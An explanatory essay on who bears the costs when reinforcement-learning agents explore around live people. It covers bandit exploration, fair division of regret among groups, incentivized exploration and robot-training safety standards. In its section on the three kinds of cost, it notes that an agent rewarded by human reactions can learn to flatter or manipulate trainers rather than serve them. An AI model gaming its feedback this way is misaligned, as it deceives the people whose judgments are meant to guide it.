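# Who Bears the Cost When a Learning Agent Explores Alongside Live Human Trainers

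## How an agent learns by trial and error with people in the loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by acting and receiving a number that scores the result of each action. The agent may steer a robot arm, pick the next item in a news feed, or write replies in a chat window. Much of the learning takes place in simulators, where a bad action wastes only computing time. But some agents learn while people train, supervise or use them, so some of the trials affect people. Those people are often not the ones who later benefit from the improved agent, so it matters who they are, what burden the trials place on them, and whether they had any say.

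*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as a running example. Engineers have already trained the robot in general surroundings, but in a new home it still has to learn where the owners keep things and what they would rather it didn't do. The state is the situation as the robot's sensors register it, such as a wet cup on the counter and someone standing at the sink. The action is what the robot does next, such as putting the cup in the left-hand cupboard. The reward signal is the number that training is meant to increase, and the policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. The robot learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward over time. The total matters because the reward for an action can come later, as when opening the cupboard brings no reward until the cup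 is inside.

The rules of a board game define the reward, but the right place for a cup in a cupboard depends on what its particular owners like. Metz and colleagues point out that for many real problems, writing down a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. People are therefore in the loop mainly so that the agent can estimate the reward from what they say and do.

### Why the agent must try actions that look worse

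In the simplest version of the problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown, and its situation never changes. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) gives an example of how learning can get stuck. Two options each have a fixed but unknown reward, and the first looks better in advance. Suppose diners expect 0.6 from restaurant A and 0.5 from restaurant B. The first diner goes to A and reports 0.55. This still beats the 0.5 expected from B, so every later diner also goes to A, and nobody discovers B's reward, even if it is 0.9.

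Chance makes this worse. Imagine an app with two kinds of reminder, one that pleases half of its users and one that pleases four in five. The app tries each once, then always sends the one with the higher success rate so far. If the better reminder reaches someone who dislikes it and the worse one reaches someone who likes it, their success rates are 0% and 100%. The worse reminder's rate can fall but never reach zero, so the app never sends the better one again. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so one app in ten would be stuck after two messages.

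The remedy is exploration, which means trying an action to learn its result even though another action currently looks better. The simplest method is to choose at random a small share of the time and otherwise take the best-looking action. More sophisticated methods waste fewer trials, but all of them take some actions to gather information, and when those actions are treatments, messages or movements near a body, they affect a person. Slivkins notes that the original motivation for bandit problems was to design "ethical" medical trials that would yield useful data while doing patients as little harm as possible.

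### What people do in the loop

A human trainer's most direct job is to score what the agent does. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Participants dragged a mouse up for good and down for bad, sending a number between −1 and +1, while the robot kept acting without waiting for them. All but one succeeded. On average, they sent about 77 rewards for every 100 actions, but they did not use them quite as the algorithm assumed. Nearly 70% of the rewards were positive, and positive rewards were already more common in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Many people also rewarded an object that the robot was about to need, as a hint, though their instructions were to give feedback only.

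People find it easier to compare two behaviours than to rate one, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). But each comparison carries little information, so the agent needs many of them. A ranking of several behaviours carries more information but is harder to make. Demonstrations carry even more, but they require someone who can do the task. An agent can also query a person, usually about the cases where its estimate is least certain, so that it needs to ask fewer questions.

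A person watching a robot can take the controls when it is about to do damage. Roboticists have long used such interventions as examples for the robot to imitate. *OHP-RL* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work that uses them in live reinforcement learning, so that a takeover both protects the surroundings and trains the robot.

People who simply use a product can also be trainers, in the sense that the agent learns from their reactions. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and it trains the model on whether programmers press Tab to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 −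 p), or p − 0.25, so showing one is better than showing nothing only when p is above a quarter. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to send out a new version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher rate of acceptance.

Chat offers similar signals. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages from over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were renewed attempts that contained some feedback on the previous answer, and 1.25% were praise, so a model that learns from its users will learn mostly from answers that fell short. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes how to train directly on such follow-up messages. Both methods used recorded conversations, and neither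 required giving anyone an odd answer just to see the reaction, so people can be part of the training without an agent exploring on them.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits most of these activities into one formula. It treats anything the person does, such as a comparison, a correction or a press of the off switch, as a choice c from a set of options, made with probability proportional to exp(β · r(c)). Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time. The agent infers the rewards that best explain the person's choices. At best, the formula represents a tired trainer with a low β, and it cannot distinguish a trainer who is being kind to the robot from one who is satisfied.

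### Ten thousand interactions

Suppose an agent has 10,000 interactions, each with a different person, and takes a random action in 10% of them. If one in 50 of those 1,000 random actions bothers or hurts someone, 20 people have a bad experience. Later users get the improved policy. If it spares even one in 1,000 of them a bad experience, a million later users have 1,000 fewer bad experiences. Exploration then prevents far more bad experiences than it causes, but the 20 people it harmed are not the ones who benefit. *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this problem in economic terms, noting that exploration serves the common good but no individual has a reason of their own to accept its harms for the sake of others.

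The 20 includes people who would have been bothered or hurt even without exploration. If the agent's usual action would have bothered one person in 200, that accounts for five of the 1,000, and exploration accounts for only 15. "Bothers or hurts" also combines harms of very different severity, such as a useless suggestion and a broken finger.

An agent that keeps exploring at 10% leaves another 20 people worse off for every further 10,000 interactions, long after it has learned most of what there is to learn. Slivkins gives a textbook schedule in which the exploration rate falls as one over the cube root of the number of interactions so far. Over 10,000 interactions, this schedule produces roughly 700 random actions and leaves about 14 people worse off. About 150 of the random actions fall in the first thousand interactions and fewer than 50 in the last thousand, so early users bear a larger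 share of the harm. Regret, the standard measure in the field, is the total reward lost by not taking the best action from the start, and does not show how the loss is divided among groups.

### Five positions a person can be in

Who the 20 people are, what they know, what they get out of taking part and whether they can leave all depend on the setting.

Paid trainers score or compare the agent's outputs, or demonstrate what it should do. They know they are training something, though not necessarily which product or for what purpose. They earn a wage and can quit, but they lose that income if they do. Since they mostly judge recorded or written output, few of the agent's bad actions affect them much, although upsetting text can still distress them.

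A supervisor watches the agent act and can stop it or take over. The supervisor is usually the best-informed person present, often an engineer with a stake in the result. Supervisors can resign, but they cannot reasonably leave in the middle of the job, because looking away while the robot is moving removes everyone else's protection.

Consenting study participants know that they are in an experiment. The 18 cake teachers received between $5 and $10, depending on how well their robot did, and played for as long as they felt necessary. According to *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), a planned experiment also lets the operator know beforehand which group the unusual actions will affect and cap the resulting loss. In that analysis, the loss from open-ended exploration has no cap and can fall on anyone at any time. An experiment's cap, however, is only as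 good as the simulation used to set it.

The user who does not know about the training is probably by far the most common of the five. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large US chatbot developers as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. The policies are public, but people rarely read them, and OpenAI spread the relevant information over at least six. Users who can opt out may lose features by doing so. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that Google users who refuse broader reuse of their chats lose the continuity of those chats.

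This shows only that users end up as trainers without noticing, not that the six companies explore on their users. These users get the product and perhaps a better version later. They can stop using it, but they have no particular reason to if they have never heard of the training, and some services are hard to give up. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues worry about systems that experiment autonomously on people in transport and healthcare, on which whole populations depend. Whether accepting the terms of service amounts to consent is a question for research ethics.

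Bystanders, such as a pedestrian on the pavement or a worker at the next bench, do not train the agent but are exposed to what it does. They may know nothing about it, and they gain nothing in particular from it. They can avoid it only by leaving a place where they may need to be. Researchers do not usually ask for their consent. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), on robotic rubbish bins, and *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), on a robot in a city street, both report that the researchers sought no consent from passers-by who were only incidentally involved. Both studies had approval from an ethics board. This seems reasonable for the bins, because hidden human operators were steering them and the researchers judged the encounters trivial. It would be harder to promise that encounters would be trivial if the machine were still learning to steer.

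People also move between positions. A supervisor often stands within the robot's reach, and a pedestrian who swerves around a delivery robot unknowingly becomes a trainer if the robot learns from the swerve.

### Three kinds of cost

An agent that moves heavy objects or chooses treatments can physically harm people. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot using "model-free" methods, which learn without an internal model for predicting results, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. A person nearby could be hurt the first time the robot tries such an action.

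Burden is the time and attention that training takes from a person, and the fatigue and annoyance it causes. It is small on each occasion but adds up. Cursor's engineers describe wrong suggestions as a distraction that breaks the flow of work, and with hundreds of millions of requests a day, even slight distractions become a large burden. By contrast, Gu and colleagues describe the human labour needed for oversight in complex real-world tasks as prohibitive. Burden can also damage the training itself, since Metz and colleagues include the trainer's exhaustion among the conditions under which people give feedback.

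The remaining risk to trainers is manipulation, which here means influencing people to give better feedback without serving them better. This can happen without ill intent. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward, and if the reward comes from people's reactions, flattering a trainer can raise it just as helping does. In the cake experiment, participants gave more rewards once they believed their feedback was helping the robot learn. The reward therefore depended partly on how the learner appeared to them, and a learner's behaviour can change how it appears.

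These costs fall unevenly on the five positions. A rater at a desk runs almost no bodily risk but carries a considerable burden, and the reverse is true of a bystander on the pavement. The agent can manipulate anyone whose reaction counts towards its reward, including a user who doesn't know their reaction is being counted, but not a pure bystander.

### Exploration, or a trained policy that fails

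A learning agent can cause harm by exploring or by following a bad policy. A simple test is whether the agent would have taken the same action with its learning switched off. The harm comes from the policy if it would have, and from exploration if the agent took the action only to learn the result.

Harm caused by exploration is easy to confuse with harm caused by an already trained policy, and many incidents cited as dangers of learning agents are of the second kind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising harm from an algorithm's learning process, and lists two fatal crashes under that heading, one involving a Tesla on autopilot in 2016 and the other an Uber test car in 2018. Neither account describes the car trying an unfamiliar manoeuvre to find out what would happen.

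The paper defends the wider usage on the grounds that carmakers gather data from vehicles on public roads to train the next version, so the public serves as a testing ground whether or not any single action is an experiment. This argument has some merit, because a company that releases a version partly to see how it performs is exploring with whole policies, even when every action is the policy's best guess. Cursor comes close to doing this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an agent that can reach Cursor's users in a new version as often as every five hours, after a round of tests. For cases like these, the test should become whether the company would have released the version if it had nothing to learn from the release.

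The distinction matters in practice because the remedies can conflict. An agent's exploration does less harm if the agent explores less or explores under a constraint, which is a limit on some measured harm that designers keep separate from the reward. But the same caution can make the finished policy worse. For example, if designers keep a robot out of all crowded corridors during training, it will have had no practice with crowds when it first encounters one after training.

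## How the cost of exploration is divided among people

To see who pays for exploration, researchers compute regret separately for each group of people. For every visit by a member of the group, they take the average reward of the best option available and subtract the average reward of the option the algorithm chose. The sum of these differences is the group's regret. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, define it as

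R_g(T) = E[ Σ 1(g_t = g) · (μ(a*_t) − μ(a_t)) ]

The sum runs over visits t = 1 to T. At visit t, a_t is the chosen option and a*_t is the best one, and μ is an option's average reward. The term 1(g_t = g) equals one when the visitor belongs to group g and zero otherwise, and E is the average over chance.

The groups' regrets add up to the total, and standard algorithms minimise only the total. By that standard, a plan that gives two groups a regret of 50 each is as good as one that gives the first group 100 and the second none, and a plan that gives the first group 99 and the second none is better than both. If each trial adds less regret for one group than for another, minimising the total shifts the trials onto the group that loses less.

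### When a majority changes what a minority gets

One group's visits also affect what the algorithm tries on everyone else, a side effect that economists call an externality. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a navigation app that sends drivers over one of two bridges without yet knowing the travel times. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the 5% in the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can take either. The app can make a mistake only with this last group, 25 of every 10,000 drivers.

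Suppose the app uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that scores each option by its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest score. An option's bonus shrinks as the app collects more data about it. When everyone uses the app, it soon has plenty of data about the top bridge and little about the bottom one, so it sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge. If only the minority used the app, most of the data would be about the bottom bridge, and the app would send the same drivers over the top bridge.

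Whether the majority's presence hurts or helps the minority therefore depends on which bridge is faster. If the top bridge is faster, the minority's regret grows like √T with the majority present but stays below a constant without it. If the bottom bridge is faster, the results swap. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can come close to the better of the two results in both cases. In their proof, the difference in reward between the bridges is 1/√T, which is too small to tell reliably from T observations which bridge is better.

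That choice also keeps the loss in this example very small, though the theorem shows that more data can leave a group worse off. With 10,000 drivers, the difference is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 25 drivers with a choice can lose at most 0.25 in total. With a million drivers, 2,500 of them can lose at most 2.5 in total.

Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological", because the bridges become more alike as the planned number of drivers rises. If the difference stays fixed and the app keeps running, the majority can only help the minority in the long run. Drivers without a choice supply ample data about both bridges, so the others benefit without having to explore. A minority on its own would have to keep testing the top bridge now and then.

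This narrows the 2018 result but doesn't refute it. Baek and Farias accept that the majority can hurt the minority early on. Their long-run measure excludes any loss that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of visits, though the early drivers still bear that loss. For a more general model, where options share features, they also leave open whether the policy with the lowest total loss can make a group worse off alongside other groups than it would be alone.

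Raghavan and colleagues show that if users' circumstances vary enough, an algorithm that always takes the best-looking option performs almost as well as any other, including for the minority. The variation among users provides the information that the algorithm would otherwise have to explore to get. But the theorem requires random variation in every feature of every option, and the bridge example has none.

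### Letting others explore

People can also leave exploration to others on purpose. When someone learns alone by a reliable method, their regret grows at least logarithmically with time. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) show that a free rider who watches such a learner can keep regret below a constant, however long the process lasts.

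If the free rider sees both the other player's choices and the results, it can rely on that player's exploration as long as the player has very probably tried every option at least γ ln t times by time t. The constant γ must exceed 2 ln 2/Δ², where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best option and the next best. For a gap of 0.1, each option needs about 139 ln t trials. The free rider checks the counts at intervals of doubling length, runs any missing trials itself, and then sticks with the option that has the best average.

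A free rider who sees only the choices can copy the option the other player has picked most often. This works if the other player's losses are very likely to become a negligible share of the time played. Specifically, for any fraction ε, the probability that the losses exceed εt by time t must fall faster than 1/t. Low average regret is not enough. Jung and colleagues construct a player whose average regret is only logarithmic but who occasionally picks a bad option for a very long stretch, and the copier's average regret grows in proportion to time. The usual upper-confidence-bound algorithms, including LinUCB, satisfy both conditions when suitably tuned.

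Free riding is harder when tastes differ. A colleague's repeat visits to a loud restaurant are little help to someone who doesn't know whether the colleague likes noise. Jung and colleagues prove that a free rider who doesn't know both the others' tastes and their results may be unable to do better than logarithmic regret. A free rider who knows both can achieve constant regret if their own tastes are a weighted combination of the others' and the others have tried every option often enough.

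If everyone waits for someone else to explore, too little exploration happens. One remedy is to stop sharing results with those who don't contribute. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) proposes a scheme in which participants first show which option they tried and receive the others' results only if it was the option assigned to them. Anyone may leave and learn alone, but then gets no more shared data. No participant gains by being the only one to deviate, and with m participants, each one's regret can fall to roughly 1/m of what it would be if they learned alone. Participants must be able to verify one another's choices and results, so the scheme is better suited to hospitals that pool data than to strangers using an app.

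Keeping results private can also increase exploration. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players see one another's choices but not one another's outcomes, and they always experiment more than when outcomes are public. A player may keep experimenting partly to convince the others that experimenting is going well, so that they do it too. Total experimentation can exceed what is best for the group.

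### Bargaining over who explores

When a central algorithm assigns the trials, free riding can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an option needs 100 trials before the algorithm can rule it out, and each trial costs group A 0.1 and group B 0.3. Exploring alone would cost A 10 and B 30. If the groups share results, the total cost is lowest when A does all 100 trials. A then bears a cost of 10, the same as if it had explored alone, and B bears none.

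Baek and Farias prove that this pattern is general. In their basic model, some options are open to several groups and others to only one. Under any policy that minimises total regret in the long run, the group whose best available option is the worst gains nothing from sharing. That group does the trials because it has the least to lose from a bad one. A standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm produces this result with no instruction to treat groups differently. Whenever the uncertain option's score rises above that of A's best option, A tries it, which lowers the score before it can reach the higher level at which B would try it.

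As an alternative, they use a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The groups choose the plan that maximises the product of their savings compared with exploring alone. If A does x of the 100 trials, A saves 10 − 0.1x and B saves 0.3x. The product is zero at x = 0 and x = 100 and peaks at x = 50. Each group then saves half the cost of exploring alone, but the total cost is 20, twice what it would be if A did all the trials.

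Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- No other plan makes one group better off without making another worse off.
- Groups in identical positions get identical results.
- Changing the units in which a group measures its reward makes no difference.
- Removing plans that the rule did not choose makes no difference.

B loses three times as much as A because of the condition on units. The rule is based on each group's saving relative to what it could have saved, not on a comparison of A's and B's losses.

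*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) does compare losses directly, and minimises the regret of the worst-off group. In the example, this gives 75 trials for A and 25 for B.

| Plan | Trials by A | Trials by B | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 100 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Cheapest joint plan | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
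| Nash bargaining | 50 | 50 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | 75 | 25 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Equal losses look fairer if people should bear the same burden. But group A then avoids only a quarter of the loss it would bear alone, while group B avoids three quarters, so someone who thinks both should benefit in proportion would prefer the Nash plan. The choice depends on which view of fairness one holds, and mathematics cannot settle that. Treating equal losses as equal burdens also assumes that 0.1 of reward means the same to both groups, which is doubtful if one group loses minutes and the other loses sleep.

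Blanchard and Goyal also work out when sharing helps over a limited period. If all G groups can use all the options, sharing cuts the worst-off group's guaranteed regret by a factor of about √G, so 100 groups would each have about a tenth of the regret they'd have alone. If the groups have no options in common, sharing doesn't reduce regret. Their algorithm spreads trials of the undecided options over the groups while capping each group's estimated loss, and comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result.

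### What the fairer split costs

In the worked example, sharing can save the two groups 30 in total, and Nash bargaining gives up 10 of that. Baek and Farias call the lost share, here one third, the price of fairness. In randomly generated problems, its median was about 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. In problems they built to be lopsided, it was 33% and 52%, respectively. In their simulation of two groups over 3,000 visits, the Nash policy's total regret was 4.7% higher than the lowest-regret policy's.

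The question of who explores is most pressing in medicine, for example in trials that assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better so far. Baek and Farias used data on 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They sorted doses into low, medium and high, and calculated how much regret each of three racial groups would accumulate while an algorithm learned the right dose. The figures below give each group's regret as a multiple of the logarithm of the number of patients.

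| Plan | Race group A | Race group B | Race group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Cheapest joint plan | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Under the plan with the lowest total regret, group C bears 90% of the regret and gains little from sharing. Nash bargaining cuts group C's regret by about a quarter and raises the total by only 1%. Group B bears most of the increase, and its regret rises to more than four times its previous level. When Baek and Farias divided the patients by age instead, the effect was much smaller. Regret for those under 70 fell from 151.6 to 149.3, and the total rose by 2.2%.

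These results were calculated for an ideal long run, and no patient received a dose from either policy. They suggest that the burden of exploration can be divided more fairly without adding much to the total. They are weaker evidence about how this would work in a real clinic, where the algorithm would have to learn each group's burden while dividing it.

### Early users and late users

Even within a single group, people who arrive early explore for those who come later. In *Envious Explore and Exploit*, Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025) imagine two options whose rewards change daily, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first visitor of the day gets option 1, for an average reward of 1/2. The second gets option 1 if it paid the first visitor at least 1/2 and option 2 otherwise, for an average of 5/8.

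A commuter who always leaves first would fall behind by 1/8 a day, or 10 units after 80 days. If the order is random each day, the largest gap between users grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of days. If the system can influence who comes first, the gap stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of days. Taking turns is a simple remedy, but it requires people who come back, so it can't help a patient who gets only one treatment.

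For one-time users, some researchers replace the average reward with the geometric mean, which falls sharply when some people do badly. If half the users get 0.9 and half get 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) uses this approach, known as Nash regret, for settings such as clinical trials. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) points out a gap in the usual definition, which averages over chance for each user before taking the geometric mean. An algorithm that gives each user 0.9 or 0.1 by coin toss then scores 0.5, because every user had the same chances. The 2026 paper takes the geometric mean within each run first, so the score reflects what users actually received and is about 0.3.

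### Paying or informing people so that they explore

The bargaining models assume that the algorithm decides who explores, but often it can only recommend, and users may refuse. One solution is to pay users to explore. In the worked example, B could pay A 7 to do all 100 trials. A would then lose 3 and B would lose 7, which is better for both than losing 5 and 15 under the Nash plan, and the total cost would stay at 10.

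But payment can distort the feedback, since someone paid to try a restaurant may rate it more kindly. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) includes this bias in its model and still keeps both total regret and total payments growing more slowly than the number of users, T. When the options lie along a line, as prices do, both totals grow roughly like T^(2/3), so the average payment per user shrinks towards zero as T grows.

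The other solution is to control what users know. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) use an example with two options. The first has a fixed reward equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the second is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The first user picks option 1, which has the higher expected reward, and only the system sees the result.

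Suppose the system then recommends option 2 to the second user whenever option 1 turned out to be worth less than 0.8. The user knows this rule but not what option 1 was worth, so they can infer from the recommendation only that option 1 is worth between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average. Option 2 is also worth 0.4 on average, so the user has no reason to refuse. But if option 1 was worth 0.7, the user has given up 0.3 on average to benefit later users, and would have refused had they known.

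The method fails if users may have heard the results elsewhere and the system can't identify those users. Chakarov and colleagues show that if each user has a 50% chance of knowing the full history, and option 1 is worth more than 0.4, no recommendation to try option 2 will satisfy both informed and uninformed users. The system then never learns about option 2. Sending users well-chosen information instead of a recommendation solves the problem in this example, but in some other examples nothing works.

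Earlier schemes also required the system and its users to share the same initial beliefs. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes that requirement if users don't know exactly where they are in the queue. A user who knows they are customer number 113,495 might work out that it is their turn to explore, but one who is unsure by about 500 places either way can expect the recommendation to be nearly the best choice on average. Starting such a scheme can also take many users, and for some sets of options the number grows exponentially with the number of features. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) avoids that growth when the options form a ball in the space of features.

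### Consent, injury and people who leave

The information schemes work only because the system withholds the fact that would matter most to the person deciding. This weakens any defense of the schemes as a kind of consent, even though users know the rule, nobody lies to them, and following the recommendation is their best choice given what they know. If the system told the second user that option 1 was worth 0.7 and asked for help with a test, a selfish user would decline and an altruistic one might agree. The models don't include altruistic users, although volunteers for medical research often have such motives.

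In Nash bargaining, a designer picks the groups, estimates their costs and computes the split, so the groups don't negotiate here either. The rule compares each group's outcome with exploring alone, but a person's real alternative may be not to use the product at all. A "saving" of 5 then means little to a member of group A who never wanted to explore.

Regret does not measure injury separately because it is a sum of average losses. A hundred slightly slow journeys can count for as much as one serious crash, depending on the numbers the designer assigns. The warfarin study scores each dose as right or wrong, so giving a high dose to a patient who needs a low one counts as no worse than giving a medium dose, even though too much of a blood thinner can cause dangerous bleeding. Even conservative bandits, which keep the total reward close to that of a trusted default, do not by themselves limit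 the harm to any one person.

People who leave distort the measure of a group's regret. Someone who quits after one bad trial adds one loss and nothing afterwards, so a group can appear to be doing better because its unhappiest members have gone. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2019) comes closest to modelling this. In its model, each user visits once, but users who like a given option become more likely to arrive as that option earns more rewards. For instance, a news site that pleases conservatives attracts more conservatives.

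Under these conditions, a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm has some chance of never earning a reward from the best option. If it shows that option to a few people who don't like it, the option's score falls, while successes with other options bring in more people with other tastes. Shah and colleagues fix this by giving the next trial to whichever option has earned the least so far, which keeps the audience mixed until the algorithm has enough evidence. Their algorithm then shows everyone the option that appears to have the highest reward, and the audience shifts towards people who like it. Regret is measured against a policy that does this from the start, so the algorithm is counted as succeeding even as everyone else gradually disappears.

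## Physical danger to people who train robots

An average over many small losses can hide a serious injury such as a crushed hand, so safety agencies count accidents and record what people were doing at the time. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from the US workplace safety agency, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during installation, programming, testing and adjustment rather than during normal operation. Industrial robots usually operate behind a fence, but the people who program or adjust them often have to stand within their reach.

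*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) cites a Swedish count of 36 robot accidents that injured workers. Of these, 14 happened in normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or set-up, with no breakdown of the other seven. But a factory robot spends most of its hours in normal operation. If repair, programming and set-up took up 5% of the hours, an hour of that work would have been about 20 times as dangerous as an hour of normal operation. The 5% is a guess, and at 20% the ratio would be a little over four.

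The count dates from 1984, when factory robots replayed fixed programs, so these accidents almost certainly did not involve exploration. They are still relevant because training a learning robot also puts someone within reach of a machine that may move in a way they don't expect. In one accident that OSHA describes as typical, a robot struck a worker during a programming sequence, although it was working as its installers intended. OSHA's list of possible causes includes the worker not knowing the program and not being able to see well. The first of these applies to anyone near an agent that is exploring, because nobody knows in advance what it will do.

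Experience doesn't remove the danger. OSHA considers overfamiliarity with a robot the most common problem, because it makes people more willing to stand somewhere dangerous. The first publicly documented robot death in the United States, in July 1984, fits this description. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the victim had 15 years' experience in die casting and had completed a week's course on the robot less than three weeks earlier. He entered the robot's enclosure while it was running automatically, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole" meant to stop the arm from swinging erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and a colleague found him only after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. He died five days later.

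Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the man's behaviour may have been the main cause, since his trainers and fellow workers had warned him to stay out. But the barrier around the robot had gaps of 81 and 48 centimetres. OSHA describes what appears to be the same accident and lists poor fencing and the position of the pole as possible causes. This explanation is more useful because a company can close a gap more reliably than it can stop an experienced worker from walking through it.

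Sanderson and colleagues compare this death with four earlier ones in Japan. In all five cases, the victim had entered the robot's working area and the robot pushed or crushed them against other equipment. None of the descriptions involves a person teaching a robot at low speed. Five cases are too few to show that slow teaching is safe, but they do show that the force of sustained pushing can be as deadly as a fast impact.

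### Teach mode, the enabling device and the speed limit

In a factory, "teaching" a robot traditionally means storing a series of positions, without a reward signal. An older version of OSHA's chapter *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety* describes two ways to do this beside the robot. The teacher can press buttons on a handheld control, called a teach pendant, to move the arm from one position to the next, or can take hold of the arm and walk it through the task while the controller records its position, for example 60 times a second. Either way, the fences and sensors that normally protect people may offer no protection, because the teacher is already inside them.

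Other protections then apply. The teacher first switches the robot from automatic to manual mode, which gives the person with the pendant control of the robot and the equipment around it. To move the robot, the teacher must also hold down an enabling device, usually a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the teacher lets go or squeezes harder in a panic. The controller also limits the robot's speed to 250 millimetres per second.

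ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was thoroughly revised in 2025 but kept the speed limit. Part 2, which covers the complete installation, including tools and fences, requires a reduced-speed function with a maximum of 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. By default, the function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Designers can depart from this default if they do a more thorough risk assessment. In September 2026 the European Union listed the standard as harmonised, so a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its robots meet the corresponding safety requirements of EU machinery law.

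To see what the limit achieves, suppose a teacher takes half a second to react to a wrong movement, the arm then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and its moving parts weigh 10 kilograms.

| | At 0.25 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the teacher reacts | 12.5 cm | 50 cm |
| Distance covered while braking | 1.6 cm | 25 cm |
| Total | 14.1 cm | 75 cm |
| Kinetic energy before braking | 0.3 J | 5 J |

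At a quarter of the speed, the arm travels a quarter as far before the teacher reacts and has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A teacher standing half a metre away could stop the slow arm in time, but the fast one would hit them.

Half a second is an optimistic reaction time for someone supervising a robot that explores. A teacher who has programmed the next movement can recognise a wrong one at once, but someone watching a learning agent must first work out whether an unfamiliar movement is a mistake, a harmless experiment or a clever solution. If that takes another second, the slow arm moves another 25 centimetres and the fast one another metre.

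The speed limit also has drawbacks. A training session of 10,000 one-metre movements takes just under three hours at 1 metre per second and about 11 hours at the limit, so the trainer spends four times as long within reach of the robot. Because the slower robot can do much less damage, the limit probably still makes the trainer safer, but it adds to the burden. Caution in training can also make the finished policy worse, as with the robot kept out of crowded corridors. A robot that has only carried full cups slowly may spill them when it moves faster.

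Factory safety depends on running a robot fast only when nobody is near it. Anyone who works close to it holds a switch while it moves slowly. But live training often requires the robot to move fast while a person is nearby. A supervisor who can take over adds some protection, but only if they do so quickly enough.

### Limits on distance and contact force

Some factory robots do share their space with people, and ISO developed separate rules for them in a document called ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 revision absorbed these rules into the main standard. IBF Solutions lists three permitted arrangements:

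- Hand-guided control, in which a person steers the robot by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops when someone comes too close.
- Power and force limiting, in which contact can happen but must stay below set limits.

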